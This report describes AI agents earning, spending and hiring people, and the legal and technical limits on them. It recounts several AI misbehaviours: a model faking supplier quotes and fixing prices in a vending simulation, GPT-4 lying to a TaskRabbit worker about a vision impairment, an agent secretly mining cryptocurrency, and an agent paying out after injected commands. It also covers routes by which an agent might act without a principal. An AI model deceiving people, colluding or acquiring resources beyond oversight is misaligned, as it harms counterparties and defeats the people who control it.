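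Andon Market has a harder task because it has to attract strangers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, set prices and found painters, while Andon Labs legally employed the staff. The shop initially lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, half of that for rent. In September 2026, Slashdot relayed a newspaper's account of visiting the shop and seeing no customers.

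The Stockholm café has not recovered either. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. An agent whose running costs exceed its sales loses its principal money even if it never makes a bad purchase. However, these are single shops with no human-run shop for comparison, and many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers.

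Andon Labs also tests earning in simulation, where it can repeat the same year several times. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the average money balance at the end of five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

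The latest results come from a version in which models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A leading model can make a profit in the simulation, but this balance is less than a fifth of the human estimate, which is for a machine without these rivals.

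How Opus 5 earned the money matters as much as the amount. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented quotes from competitors when negotiating with suppliers. It also joined agreements to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It identified price fixing as a possible violation of US competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six rounds of the competition.

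Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than earlier Claude models. It also engaged in less price-fixing, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in those models. The lower profits and better conduct may be related, since lying to suppliers can be profitable, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish a link. A principal who judges agents only by their profits could still choose the one that treats other people worst.

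### How earnings loosen a budget

How far earnings stretch a budget depends on how much of the money spent comes back. Suppose the agent starts with B dollars, and every dollar it spends brings back r dollars in sales, which it spends again. Its total spending is then

B + rB + r²B + … = B / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If half of each dollar comes back, $500 supports $1,000 of purchases, and if 90 cents comes back, it supports $5,000. Once r reaches 1, the money never runs out and the starting sum no longer sets any limit.

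Two of the real trials fell well short of that point. The seven Bottleneck Labs agents had no genuine revenue, so r was zero and $300 allowed only $300 of spending. The Stockholm café took in about 36 cents in sales for each dollar that left its budget in the first month. At that rate, $500 would support about $780 of spending, though the café's setup costs make the figure a poor guide to later months. The second phase of Project Vend passed the threshold in most weeks, with human help and subject to human approval.

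Anthropic says this ability is worth watching because criminals could use AI managers to finance their activities, and because more autonomous systems may themselves have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. The second concern is consistent with Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that almost any goal calls for resources. An agent can also seek money from sources other than sales, as Luna did when it applied for a loan.

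Whether earnings weaken a spending limit depends on where they go. A card with a $500 monthly limit allows $500 of spending a month however much the agent earns, because the issuer counts only spending. If earnings go into the prepaid balance or crypto wallet that the agent spends from, each sale increases the amount it can spend. A principal who relies on the balance as the limit should therefore have the income paid into an account that the agent cannot spend from.

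## Hiring people

An AI agent can pay people to do physical tasks it can't do itself, such as carrying a parcel or walking into a shop. Agents have hired people through ordinary gig-work sites, and since February 2026 there has also been a marketplace built for agents. How much an agent with a payment card can do in the physical world depends on the price of this work and the number of people willing to do it.

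### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

The best-known early case comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Vice reported, quoting OpenAI, that the model had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

People did much more of the work than this summary suggests, according to *The TaskRabbit example* by ARC Evals, which ran the test. Researchers told the model to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page to it.

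The model offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within 16 minutes of first making contact. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and, when a second appeared, asked whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment. It left a five-star review and added a 10% tip to a bill of $28.64. The second puzzle expired before the model could submit the answer, and the researchers stopped there.

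The model could therefore instruct, deceive and pay a worker. But the researchers had suggested hiring someone and had supplied the account and the money. The model also never got into the account it had paid for.

Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo, which make AI assistants, now sell a similar arrangement. They pass tasks to human workers when their software cannot do them reliably, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian article relaying a CNBC report. Wajo's workers make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs. Duckbill lets other developers connect their own software to its workers.

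### How an agent hires someone

RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people directly. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. The first jobs included holding a sign in a crowded place for $100 and taking photos of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing" for $5, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

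An agent can use the site through an API, a set of commands that one program sends to another. It can also connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to outside tools. The company's instructions for agents, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, describe most of the process:

1. The agent opens an account with a name and an e-mail address. No person has to take part.
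2. It searches for workers by skill and maximum rate, or posts a job with a description, a price and between 1 and 500 places.
3. The site notifies the agent's software when someone applies, and the agent accepts or rejects each applicant.
4. The agent's side pays the money into escrow, which means that the marketplace holds it until the work is done.
5. The worker does the job and sends proof, such as a photo.
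6. The agent approves the work, which releases the money, or opens a dispute, which freezes it until an administrator decides.

If the agent has commissioned a particular person and does nothing after the deadline, the money goes to the worker automatically. In the company's example, this happens two days later.

Payment is the step most likely to involve the agent's human operator. A standard account receives a link to a checkout page, and when an agent books a service that a worker advertises, the operator is expected to pay, according to the instructions. An agent with a card and a browser might be able to complete the checkout itself. Enterprise accounts skip the checkout and pay after confirming that the work is complete, so a card limit may take effect only after someone has done the job. API Evangelist's July 2026 profile, *Rentahuman*, also lists payment in a dollar stablecoin and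 spending controls on the agent's wallet.

An agent cannot go and look at the result, so the worker's proof matters. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 task listings collected on 31 May 2026, nearly all from RentAHuman. Two people read the listings, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the listings, 37% asked for a photo, 31% for proof of the worker's identity and 27% for a video.

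Of the jobs, 48.5% required the worker to do something in the physical world. The rest involved desk work, such as writing or online marketing.

### What the work costs

The best price data come from Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). On 20 February 2026, the two independent researchers downloaded all 303 public listings on RentAHuman. Excluding two joke listings at about $1 million each, the offers ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. More than a third were below $10.

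Cheap human labor was available online before AI agents existed. Cabinet's *Inside the Mechanical Turk* describes Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where the 50 newest jobs on a November afternoon in 2015 paid between $0.01 and $2.50. Employers also paid Amazon a 20% fee. RentAHuman also offers errands and other physical work.

The price on a RentAHuman listing is for each worker, so the full cost is the price multiplied by the number of places. One of the offers that Mehta and Deshkumar found was $1 for a social-media action, such as following an account, with 500 places. Filling them all would cost

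$1 × 500 = $500,

before any fees. The design studio's agent, with its $500 card, could therefore buy 500 followers. At the median price, it could instead hire 20 people. The studio would lose at most $500 in either case, but the followers could make a fraudulent shop look popular to thousands of customers. Social networks would also struggle to detect them, because the accounts belong to real people.

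Requesters may be able to get some work done without paying. One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar think this practice is widespread, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no filled places. But requesters may also have closed jobs they no longer wanted, so the figure is weak evidence of cheating. A spending cap doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, because the requester spends nothing.

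### Abuse and screening

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 listings and sorted the suspicious ones into six classes: creating accounts in bulk, impersonating someone else, gathering information about places or people, manipulating social media, getting past login checks, and dishonestly collecting referral bonuses. A person who opens an account or passes an identity check for an agent lets it use their legal identity as well as their labour.

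The $25 median covers all listings, including harmless ones. Among abusive listings, the median was $1 for social-media manipulation and $60 an hour for impersonation.

The count of abusive listings depends on a broad definition. Gathering information is the largest class, with 12 listings, but seven of these came from an automated system that asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another listing asked for photos of a glacier. These jobs are harmless in themselves, but the researchers worry that the same method could collect information for an attack. A worker who sees only one small task would be unlikely to notice.

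The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on suspicious wording and on combinations such as a low price with many places. The rules flagged 52 listings, or 17.2%. The researchers had judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless.

This result probably overstates how well the rules would work elsewhere, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same listings. Their counts for the six classes also add up to 35, but the test included 51 abusive listings. They acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the rules. Still, the marketplace had left up some listings that were blatant enough for a keyword search to find.

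### Who posts the jobs

The two studies appear to disagree about how many jobs come from agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings (32.7%) arrived through programmatic channels, meaning the API or MCP. El País's report on the marketplace, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, cites YeckehZaare's finding that 87% of listings carried the label "human". The studies measured different things:

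| | 20 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 303 | 779 |
| Label "human" | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |
| Label "agent" or "bot" | 0 | 72 (9%) |
| Other label | 3 (1%) | 31 (4%) |
| Posted through the API or MCP | 99 (33%) | Not measured |

The user or the platform sets the label, and outsiders can't verify it. The channel is harder to fake because it depends on how the poster logged in. In February, all 99 listings from programmatic channels were labeled "human", so a count based on labels would have found no agents.

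One record of a job can show that the account belongs to a human while another shows that the listing came from software, and both can be accurate. Suppose a shop owner tells Claude to find someone to photograph a rival's window display, and Claude posts the job through MCP. Neither record would show that the shop owner decided to hire someone.

The channel also doesn't reliably show whether a person or an agent posted a job, since a person can write a short program that posts through the API and an agent can operate the ordinary website through a browser. Because agents can use the website, Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound on programmatic posting. It is not a lower bound on posting by autonomous agents, because some of the 99 listings may have come from people using simple programs. The share was lower after the launch rush, at 24.3% from 10 February.

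Some of the 99 listings look like the work of software. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The system that checked the library's opening hours gave workers a return address that works only on the poster's own machine. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a programming tool, posted seven software and design jobs. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." The posting speed and the return addresses are good evidence of automation, but a person could have chosen the goal in every case.

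The 72 listings with an agent or bot label in May came from only 20 display names. Three quarters of these listings were for physical tasks, compared with 45% of listings with a human label. This fits the idea that agents hire people for what software cannot do, but YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis because a few prolific posters could have produced the difference.

### Many workers, few jobs

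The marketplace RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*. These profiles belong to people offering to work, so the number doesn't measure how many agents are hiring. It may also overstate the number of workers. In the site's first days, when it claimed more than 70,000 registrations, Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reported that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles and that 13% of users had connected a crypto wallet to receive payment.

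Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". This admission is more credible because he has a commercial reason to emphasise agents, although he too relies on users to identify themselves. The large number of profiles does not contradict him, because hundreds of thousands of people can sign up for work that few agents offer.

The February figures suggest that this happened. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers, about 45 for each of the 12,049 places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 295 filled places, or 2.4%, though the fill rate in their own table is 0.8%. (In one sentence, they mistake the 295 places for listings and give a rate of 97.4%.) Even by their most favourable numbers, there were about 100 applications for every place filled.

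Workers had the same experience. Within a week of the launch, people looking for jobs had filled the board with their own advertisements, according to Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going*. A WIRED reporter offered his time at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

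Some of the completed jobs were closer to publicity or art than to an agent's practical needs. In October 2026, someone in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The customer was an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site.

Competing marketplaces had even less business. YeckehZaare checked two of them in August 2026 and found four open listings on one and none on the other. A third, the similarly named RentHuman, had earned $92 by October, according to TrustMRR, a site that publishes start-ups' revenue. RentAHuman describes larger projects in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by AI, but does not say how many jobs agents initiated.

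The iPhone agent in Bottleneck Labs' earlier trial is a clearer case of an agent choosing to hire, since it could not advertise and instead paid testers about $2 each. The agents running Andon Labs' shop and café also recruited people. But in these experiments a company had given an agent a business to run, so they cannot show how often agents hire people elsewhere.

A shortage of jobs makes it easier for an agent to hire someone. The median listing in February attracted 29 applications, and the agent needs only one person who will do the work.

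## What money cannot buy without a legal identity

An AI agent can pay a stranger to photograph a shop window, but it cannot become the stranger's employer. An employer owes wages and taxes and can be sued, which is possible only for a legal person. Several other goods also require a legal identity, however large the agent's budget. How much this requirement restricts an agent depends on whether someone with a legal identity is willing to take responsibility for its actions.

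### Three classes of goods

Some things are not for sale to anyone, whether the buyer is a human or an AI agent. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer calls these "blocked exchanges" and lists fourteen, including human beings, votes, verdicts, public offices, prizes and divine grace. He argues that each good has its own proper grounds for distribution. A verdict should follow from the evidence and an office should go to a qualified candidate, so money should not decide either one. The list changes over time. During the American Civil War, for example, a man could buy his way out of the draft for $300. People also get around the bans through bribery.

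A second class of goods is sold only to identified legal persons. A legal person is a human being, company, or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties under the law. The seller or an authority must also establish which legal person the buyer is.

Anyone who can pay can buy things in the third class, which includes most of what agents have bought so far, such as web hosting, e-mail services and errands. Sellers in this class may ask for a name but rarely check it against anything except the payment.

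| Good | Who can have it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | An identified legal person | Laws against money laundering require the bank to verify its customer |
| Land | An identified legal person | A title needs an owner who can hold it, and land records name that owner |
| Business permit | An identified legal person | The authority needs a named holder who answers for breaches |
| Professional licence | Nobody can simply buy one | The holder has to qualify, and the fee pays only for the application |
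| Insurance | An identified legal person | The policyholder must stand to lose something if the insured event happens |
| Employment contract | An identified legal person, as employer | Someone must owe the wages and taxes |
| Standing in court | A legal person | A claim needs a claimant with rights of its own; the verdict is not for sale |
| Web hosting, small errands | Usually whoever pays | Few sellers have a duty to check who the buyer is |

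Insurers require a buyer to have an "insurable interest", meaning that the buyer would suffer a legally recognised loss if the insured event happened. This rule prevents people from betting on a neighbour's house burning down. It also excludes an AI agent that owns nothing, because the law would not recognise a loss to the agent even if a fire destroyed the only computer it runs on.

Nobody's budget set includes the first class, and the budget set of an agent without a legal identity also excludes the second, whatever the value of B. Lacking a legal identity therefore limits the kinds of action open to the agent, which a spending cap does not do. It does not prevent harm from the third class, and it does little to prevent purchases of illegal goods, because people who sell things like stolen passwords don't want to check a buyer's identity.

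### How an identity check works

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks apply the rule for bank accounts. In the United States, a bank goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, which for Americans is a taxpayer number.
2. It verifies these details against a government identity document or independent records, such as a credit bureau's. Banks that open accounts online often ask for a live picture of the customer's face as well.
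3. If the customer is a company, the bank checks that the company exists. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, it also identifies each individual who owns 25% or more, and one individual with significant responsibility for running the company.
4. It compares the names with official lists, such as sanctions lists, and asks what the account is for.
5. It keeps the records, watches the account and reports suspicious activity to the government.

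Software fails at the first step because it has no date of birth, taxpayer number or passport. A better model would not help, because a program that got through with a false document would be opening the account in a human's name, not its own. Under the US rules, when an account is for something that is not a legal person, such as an informal civic club, the bank treats the individual who opens it as its customer.

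*Agent-to-Agent Finance* adds that KYC is one of several obstacles to software acting as a counterparty in regulated finance. An institution also has to review the software's permissions and any outside suppliers, and settle who is liable for what the software does.

Cloud companies have no comparable tradition of checking customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers who rent computing power from American companies. The department published a proposal three years later, which would also have required companies to report when foreign customers trained large AI models. It had not adopted the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. Without such a duty, anyone who can pay can rent computing power, unless the company chooses to check them. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI began asking organisations for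 a government identity document before giving them access to some of its advanced models through its programming interface.

Even the Commerce Department's proposal would have had a limited effect on agents. It concerned foreign customers, and an agent working for an American company would have used that company's account.

### Whether software can be a legal person

A legislature could in principle make software a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate elements, such as fundamental rights and the ability to be held liable. Neither theory requires a human body, and the law already treats companies, municipalities and ships as persons for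 some purposes.

At least four US states have passed laws that point the other way:

- Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence in 2022, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements".
- North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its general definition of "person" in 2023. Liebman notes that legislators had first proposed an outright ban and then amended it to a definition.
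- Utah went furthest, in 2024. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant personhood to artificial intelligence or recognise it. The state's definition covers the rights of companies as well as those of individuals, so a Utah court could not treat a program as a kind of corporation either.
- Tennessee excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from its definition of "person" in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

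Other states have considered similar laws. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. The bill seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced a proposal in September.

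Supporters of these laws worry about liability. If a program were a person, its developer or user could blame the program for an accident, leaving the victim to sue a defendant that might own nothing. The Regulatory Review essay accepts this concern but objects that the laws have no expiry date or procedure for reviewing new science. It says the laws close the question permanently, which is an overstatement because a later legislature can repeal them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has also challenged Utah's law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

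These statutes mostly confirm existing law. No US state had recognised an AI system as a person before they passed, and courts have declined to read that status into older laws. For example, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as an inventor, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed it.

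### Leaving a company to software

The law professor Shawn Bayern found a possible way around all this. Software cannot be a person, but a company can, and in "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC" (2014) he argued that a company might end up under the control of software alone. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible kind of American company whose owners are called members. The arrangement has four steps:

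1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the document that governs how the company makes decisions.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as a particular program decides.
4. The person leaves, and the company has no members.

The company still exists as a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. The program never becomes a legal person, but its decisions determine what the company does. Bayern chose the LLC because LLC law leaves so much to the operating agreement. Ordinary corporations are harder to use, since Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being.

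The last step is the most doubtful, because a model statute that many states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. He also proposed a fallback in which two LLCs own each other, so each has a member and no human owns either.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that such companies were possible and found the prospect alarming. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he argued that they would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controllers would give them the greatest advantage over competitors. Prison does not deter a program, and there may be nobody else to punish. A company would also give the program an identity to trade under, so the people it dealt with would not have to know that no human was in charge.

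LoPucki thought governments would struggle to stop this. He argued that a program can gain control of most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company can move to another jurisdiction if its current one tightens the rules. States also compete for the fees companies pay, and American states do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix part of this last problem in 2021 by requiring most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

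Other lawyers doubt that the arrangement would work. In "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018), Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. An operating agreement is ordinarily an agreement among members or between a member and the company, so a judge might well refuse to let one govern a company that nobody owns. Bayern answered in "Are Autonomous Entities Possible?" (2019) that such objections underestimate how flexible private law is. He argued that courts regularly enforce unusual arrangements that legislators did not foresee, and that a judge's unease about robots is not a legal ground for ignoring a statute.

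The dispute depends on how a court would read a few provisions, and no court appears to have decided it. But even if Bayern is right, and a company without people could perhaps own a warehouse, it would still need a human being to open a bank account or employ anyone. The bank must identify one individual who runs the company, even if no one owns 25% of it. The US tax authority also asks for a responsible individual when a company applies for the number it needs to employ people. LoPucki's warning therefore applies best to companies that keep their money outside banks.

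The new state laws mostly leave this route open. The North Dakota code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, excludes artificial intelligence from the definition of a person but includes limited liability companies. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey arguing that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI. A pending Ohio bill addresses this route more directly. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). Even so, Bayern's program holds no formal position, and its company could register in another state.

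Argentina has considered deliberately allowing such companies. President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a bill that would recognise an "automated company", which operates through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees. The company, not the software, would be the legal person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. The company would pay for any damage out of its own assets, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*.

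Accounts differ on the role of humans in Argentina's bill on AI-run companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported in July that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. iProfesional reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text allowed boards made up of AI agents. The government was eager to attract companies run by software, but it was under pressure to make humans responsible for them. iProfesional adds that in August Patricia Bullrich, the governing party's leader in the Senate, announced a change to require responsible humans. The bill was then still before the Senate.

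### Crypto wallets and the return of identity

Opening a bank account requires an application, but any program can create a crypto wallet by generating a random private key and calculating the matching address. The network does not require identification. An agent with no principal can therefore control money, but it cannot sue if someone steals its tokens.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that this access makes possible kinds of harm that do not arise when agents use ordinary money. Governments can identify customers, stop payments and freeze accounts through banks, but cryptocurrencies were designed to work without banks. The paper describes three resulting dangers. The first is autonomy, because nobody may be able to stop or reverse what an agent does. The second is anonymity, because nobody may be able to trace an action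 to a particular agent. The third is automaticity, which comes from smart contracts, programs that can pay a supplier automatically once they have confirmed delivery.

Automatic payment replaces part of what a legal identity does for a buyer. A supplier will often start work for a company before being paid because it can sue for payment. It cannot sue an agent with no principal, but it may not need to if a smart contract has already locked up the money. This works only where a program can confirm delivery, which is easier for a file than for a repaired roof.

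Marino and Juels illustrate the dangers with a hypothetical agent that its operator has told to increase its crypto holdings. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which keeps attracting victims after the operator has shut the agent down. They also give three real examples. An agent named Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped commands into its instructions. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to.

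The Alibaba case is the most relevant to legal identity because mining pays in tokens, which an agent could earn without a bank, an employer or a customer. But all three agents had human developers, and none of the cases shows an agent supporting itself without human backing.

Regulators concentrate KYC rules on exchanges, crypto cash machines and companies that hold customers' keys, which connect token networks to the banking system. An agent that tries to turn tokens into dollars at a regulated exchange therefore faces much the same identity questions as it would at a bank. Transaction history is also public on most networks, so once an exchange has linked an address to a customer, investigators can often trace earlier payments.

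Marino and Juels acknowledge that some exchanges and stablecoin issuers enforce these checks poorly. An agent can also skip the exchange by paying a seller who accepts tokens. The growing use of stablecoins makes this easier because the seller doesn't have to worry about a sudden fall in value.

An agent can hold money in a wallet without a legal identity, but some purchases still require one. With $10,000 in stablecoins and no principal, an agent might rent servers and pay people for errands, because those sellers deal with whoever pays. It could not own land or insure a building. Bayern's 2014 article combined the wallet with a company to fill this gap. If a court accepted this arrangement, the company could own the land while the wallet held the money.

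### Borrowing a principal's identity

The design studio's agent didn't need its own legal identity to buy a plane ticket because it relied on that of its principal, the studio. The studio had proved its identity to the bank when it opened its account, and the airline sold the seat to a named passenger.

An agent can get most of the second class of goods by using its principal's legal identity. Luna did this when Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and employed its staff, and nobody had to decide whether an AI system is a person. The principal becomes responsible for what the agent does, including contracts that may require the principal to pay more than it planned. A bank that has approved the principal may still refuse to deal with the agent.

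Payment companies are building "Know Your Agent" checks, which sound like know-your-customer (KYC) checks for software. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026) describes one from Skyfire that links an agent's identity and credentials to the services it deals with. Such a credential may help a seller recognise an agent or find the person responsible for it, but it does not enable the agent to own property or owe a debt.

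The identity limit therefore mainly constrains agents with no willing principal, such as one that has copied itself to a rented server or kept running after its operator went out of business. The UK AI Security Institute's replication tests concern this situation, and the models struggled with KYC checks, among other obstacles. Even here, a person who lends the agent their name can weaken the limit.

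A principal can also be willing to let an agent act in its name in general, but not for a particular purchase. Suppose the studio's agent uses the company's account to sign up for an advertising platform that the owner has never heard of. The company is real and its card is valid, so the platform's identity check succeeds. KYC identifies the customer when the account opens but does not establish that the customer wants each later purchase. The identity record does make it easier to find out afterwards who is responsible for the purchase.

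The studio can stop the agent from using its identity by cancelling the card, changing the passwords and telling suppliers that the agent no longer acts for it. If the agent has tokens in a wallet that only it controls, it could still rent a server from a company that accepts them. But if the company took the payment and never delivered the server, the agent could not sue.

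## Spending caps, virtual cards and merchant restrictions

An agent that uses its principal's identity can leave the principal with the bill, so most principals start by setting a spending cap, such as the design studio's $500 monthly limit. Software enforces the cap before a payment goes through. This can be difficult because an agent can make several purchases at once and a seller can charge a card more than the issuer approved.

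### The cap as an algorithm

A system that enforces a cap keeps track of two sums. The spent sum is money that has already gone. The reserved sum covers purchases that the system has approved but that the agent has not finished paying for. When the agent asks to buy something, the system applies one rule:

approve only if spent + reserved + price ≤ cap.

If the purchase passes, the system immediately adds the price to the reserved sum. When the payment goes through, it moves the amount from reserved to spent. If the purchase falls through, it removes the amount from the reserved sum.

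The check and the reservation have to happen in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. Suppose an agent with a $100 cap has spent nothing and sends two $80 requests at the same moment. If the steps are separate, this can happen:

1. The system reads the record for one request and finds $0 spent and $0 reserved. Since $80 is less than $100, it approves the purchase.
2. Before it writes down that reservation, it reads the record for the other request, finds the same two zeros and approves that purchase as well.
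3. Both payments go through, and the agent has spent $160.

If the system checks the cap and reserves the money in a single step, $80 is already reserved when it turns to the other request. The total would then be 0 + 80 + 80 = $160, so the system refuses. Without this protection, the overspending grows with the number of simultaneous requests, and twenty of them could cost $1,600.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced the error with budgets for model usage, not purchases. When several agents checked a shared budget without a lock, they overspent it in all 30 runs. Three correctly written alternatives, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning usage budgets in open-source projects, the worst of which cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched projects that already had such complaints, so the reports show that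 overruns recur but not how common they are.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system with a weaker design. It allows an agent to spend up to $10 per request and $100 a day, but its daily total counts only payments that have already gone through. As the paper describes it, the system checks the total before it records the payment, so two simultaneous requests could both pass and together exceed the daily cap.

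With atomic reservations, the money spent plus the money reserved can never exceed the cap. An approval reserves only an amount that still fits under the cap, a completed payment moves money from reserved to spent, and a cancelled purchase lowers the total. This assumes that prices are never negative, that sellers take no more than the reserved amount, and that the system cancels a reservation only when the payment can no longer happen.

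A system can easily cancel a reservation too early. If the agent's connection drops just after it sends an order, the system can't tell whether the seller has the payment. In *Agent libOS* (2026), the software that runs the agents counts the full reserved amount as used when it has no better measurement. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay in crypto tokens, keeps the reservation once a signed payment has left the system, because the agent could still send it.

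The system also needs the true price. An agent that has misread a checkout page or been tricked could report $1 for a $200 order. The payment service in *TrustBound* (2026) takes the price only from the seller's signed checkout and rejects an order with a different price.

The agent can't use reserved money for anything else. If the seller later cancels the approved $80 purchase, the system will have refused the other purchase unnecessarily. The problem is worse when nobody knows the price in advance, as with metered services. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what the model usage eventually cost. A more precise method reserved close to the true cost but added one to two seconds to each request.

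### Limits per purchase, per period and in total

A per-purchase cap limits the cost of a single mistake but not the total an agent can spend. An agent that can spend up to $50 at a time and makes 20 purchases an hour could spend $8,000 in an eight-hour day without exceeding its cap.

A per-period cap limits spending within each day, week or month, but not over the life of the agent. A cap of $500 a month allows $6,000 a year. If the cap resets each calendar month, an agent could spend $500 just before midnight on 31 March and another $500 just after. A rolling window prevents this by counting all spending in the 30 days before each request. *Velocity controls*, documentation from Cross River, a US bank that issues cards for other companies, describes a rolling 24-hour window for daily limits and either a rolling window or a calendar month for monthly limits. According to Stripe's *Issuing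 spending controls*, date-based periods start at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York.

Even a rolling window doesn't limit how fast the agent spends. Wang notes that a compromised agent could spend a whole day's budget within seconds. A lifetime cap never refills, so it suits a task with a known cost, such as booking one flight. It works poorly for a continuing job because somebody has to raise it each time the agent reaches it.

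Principals can combine these limits. In an example from Stripe, a card has limits of $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase, so a single error costs at most $100 and the agent needs at least ten purchases to reach the monthly limit.

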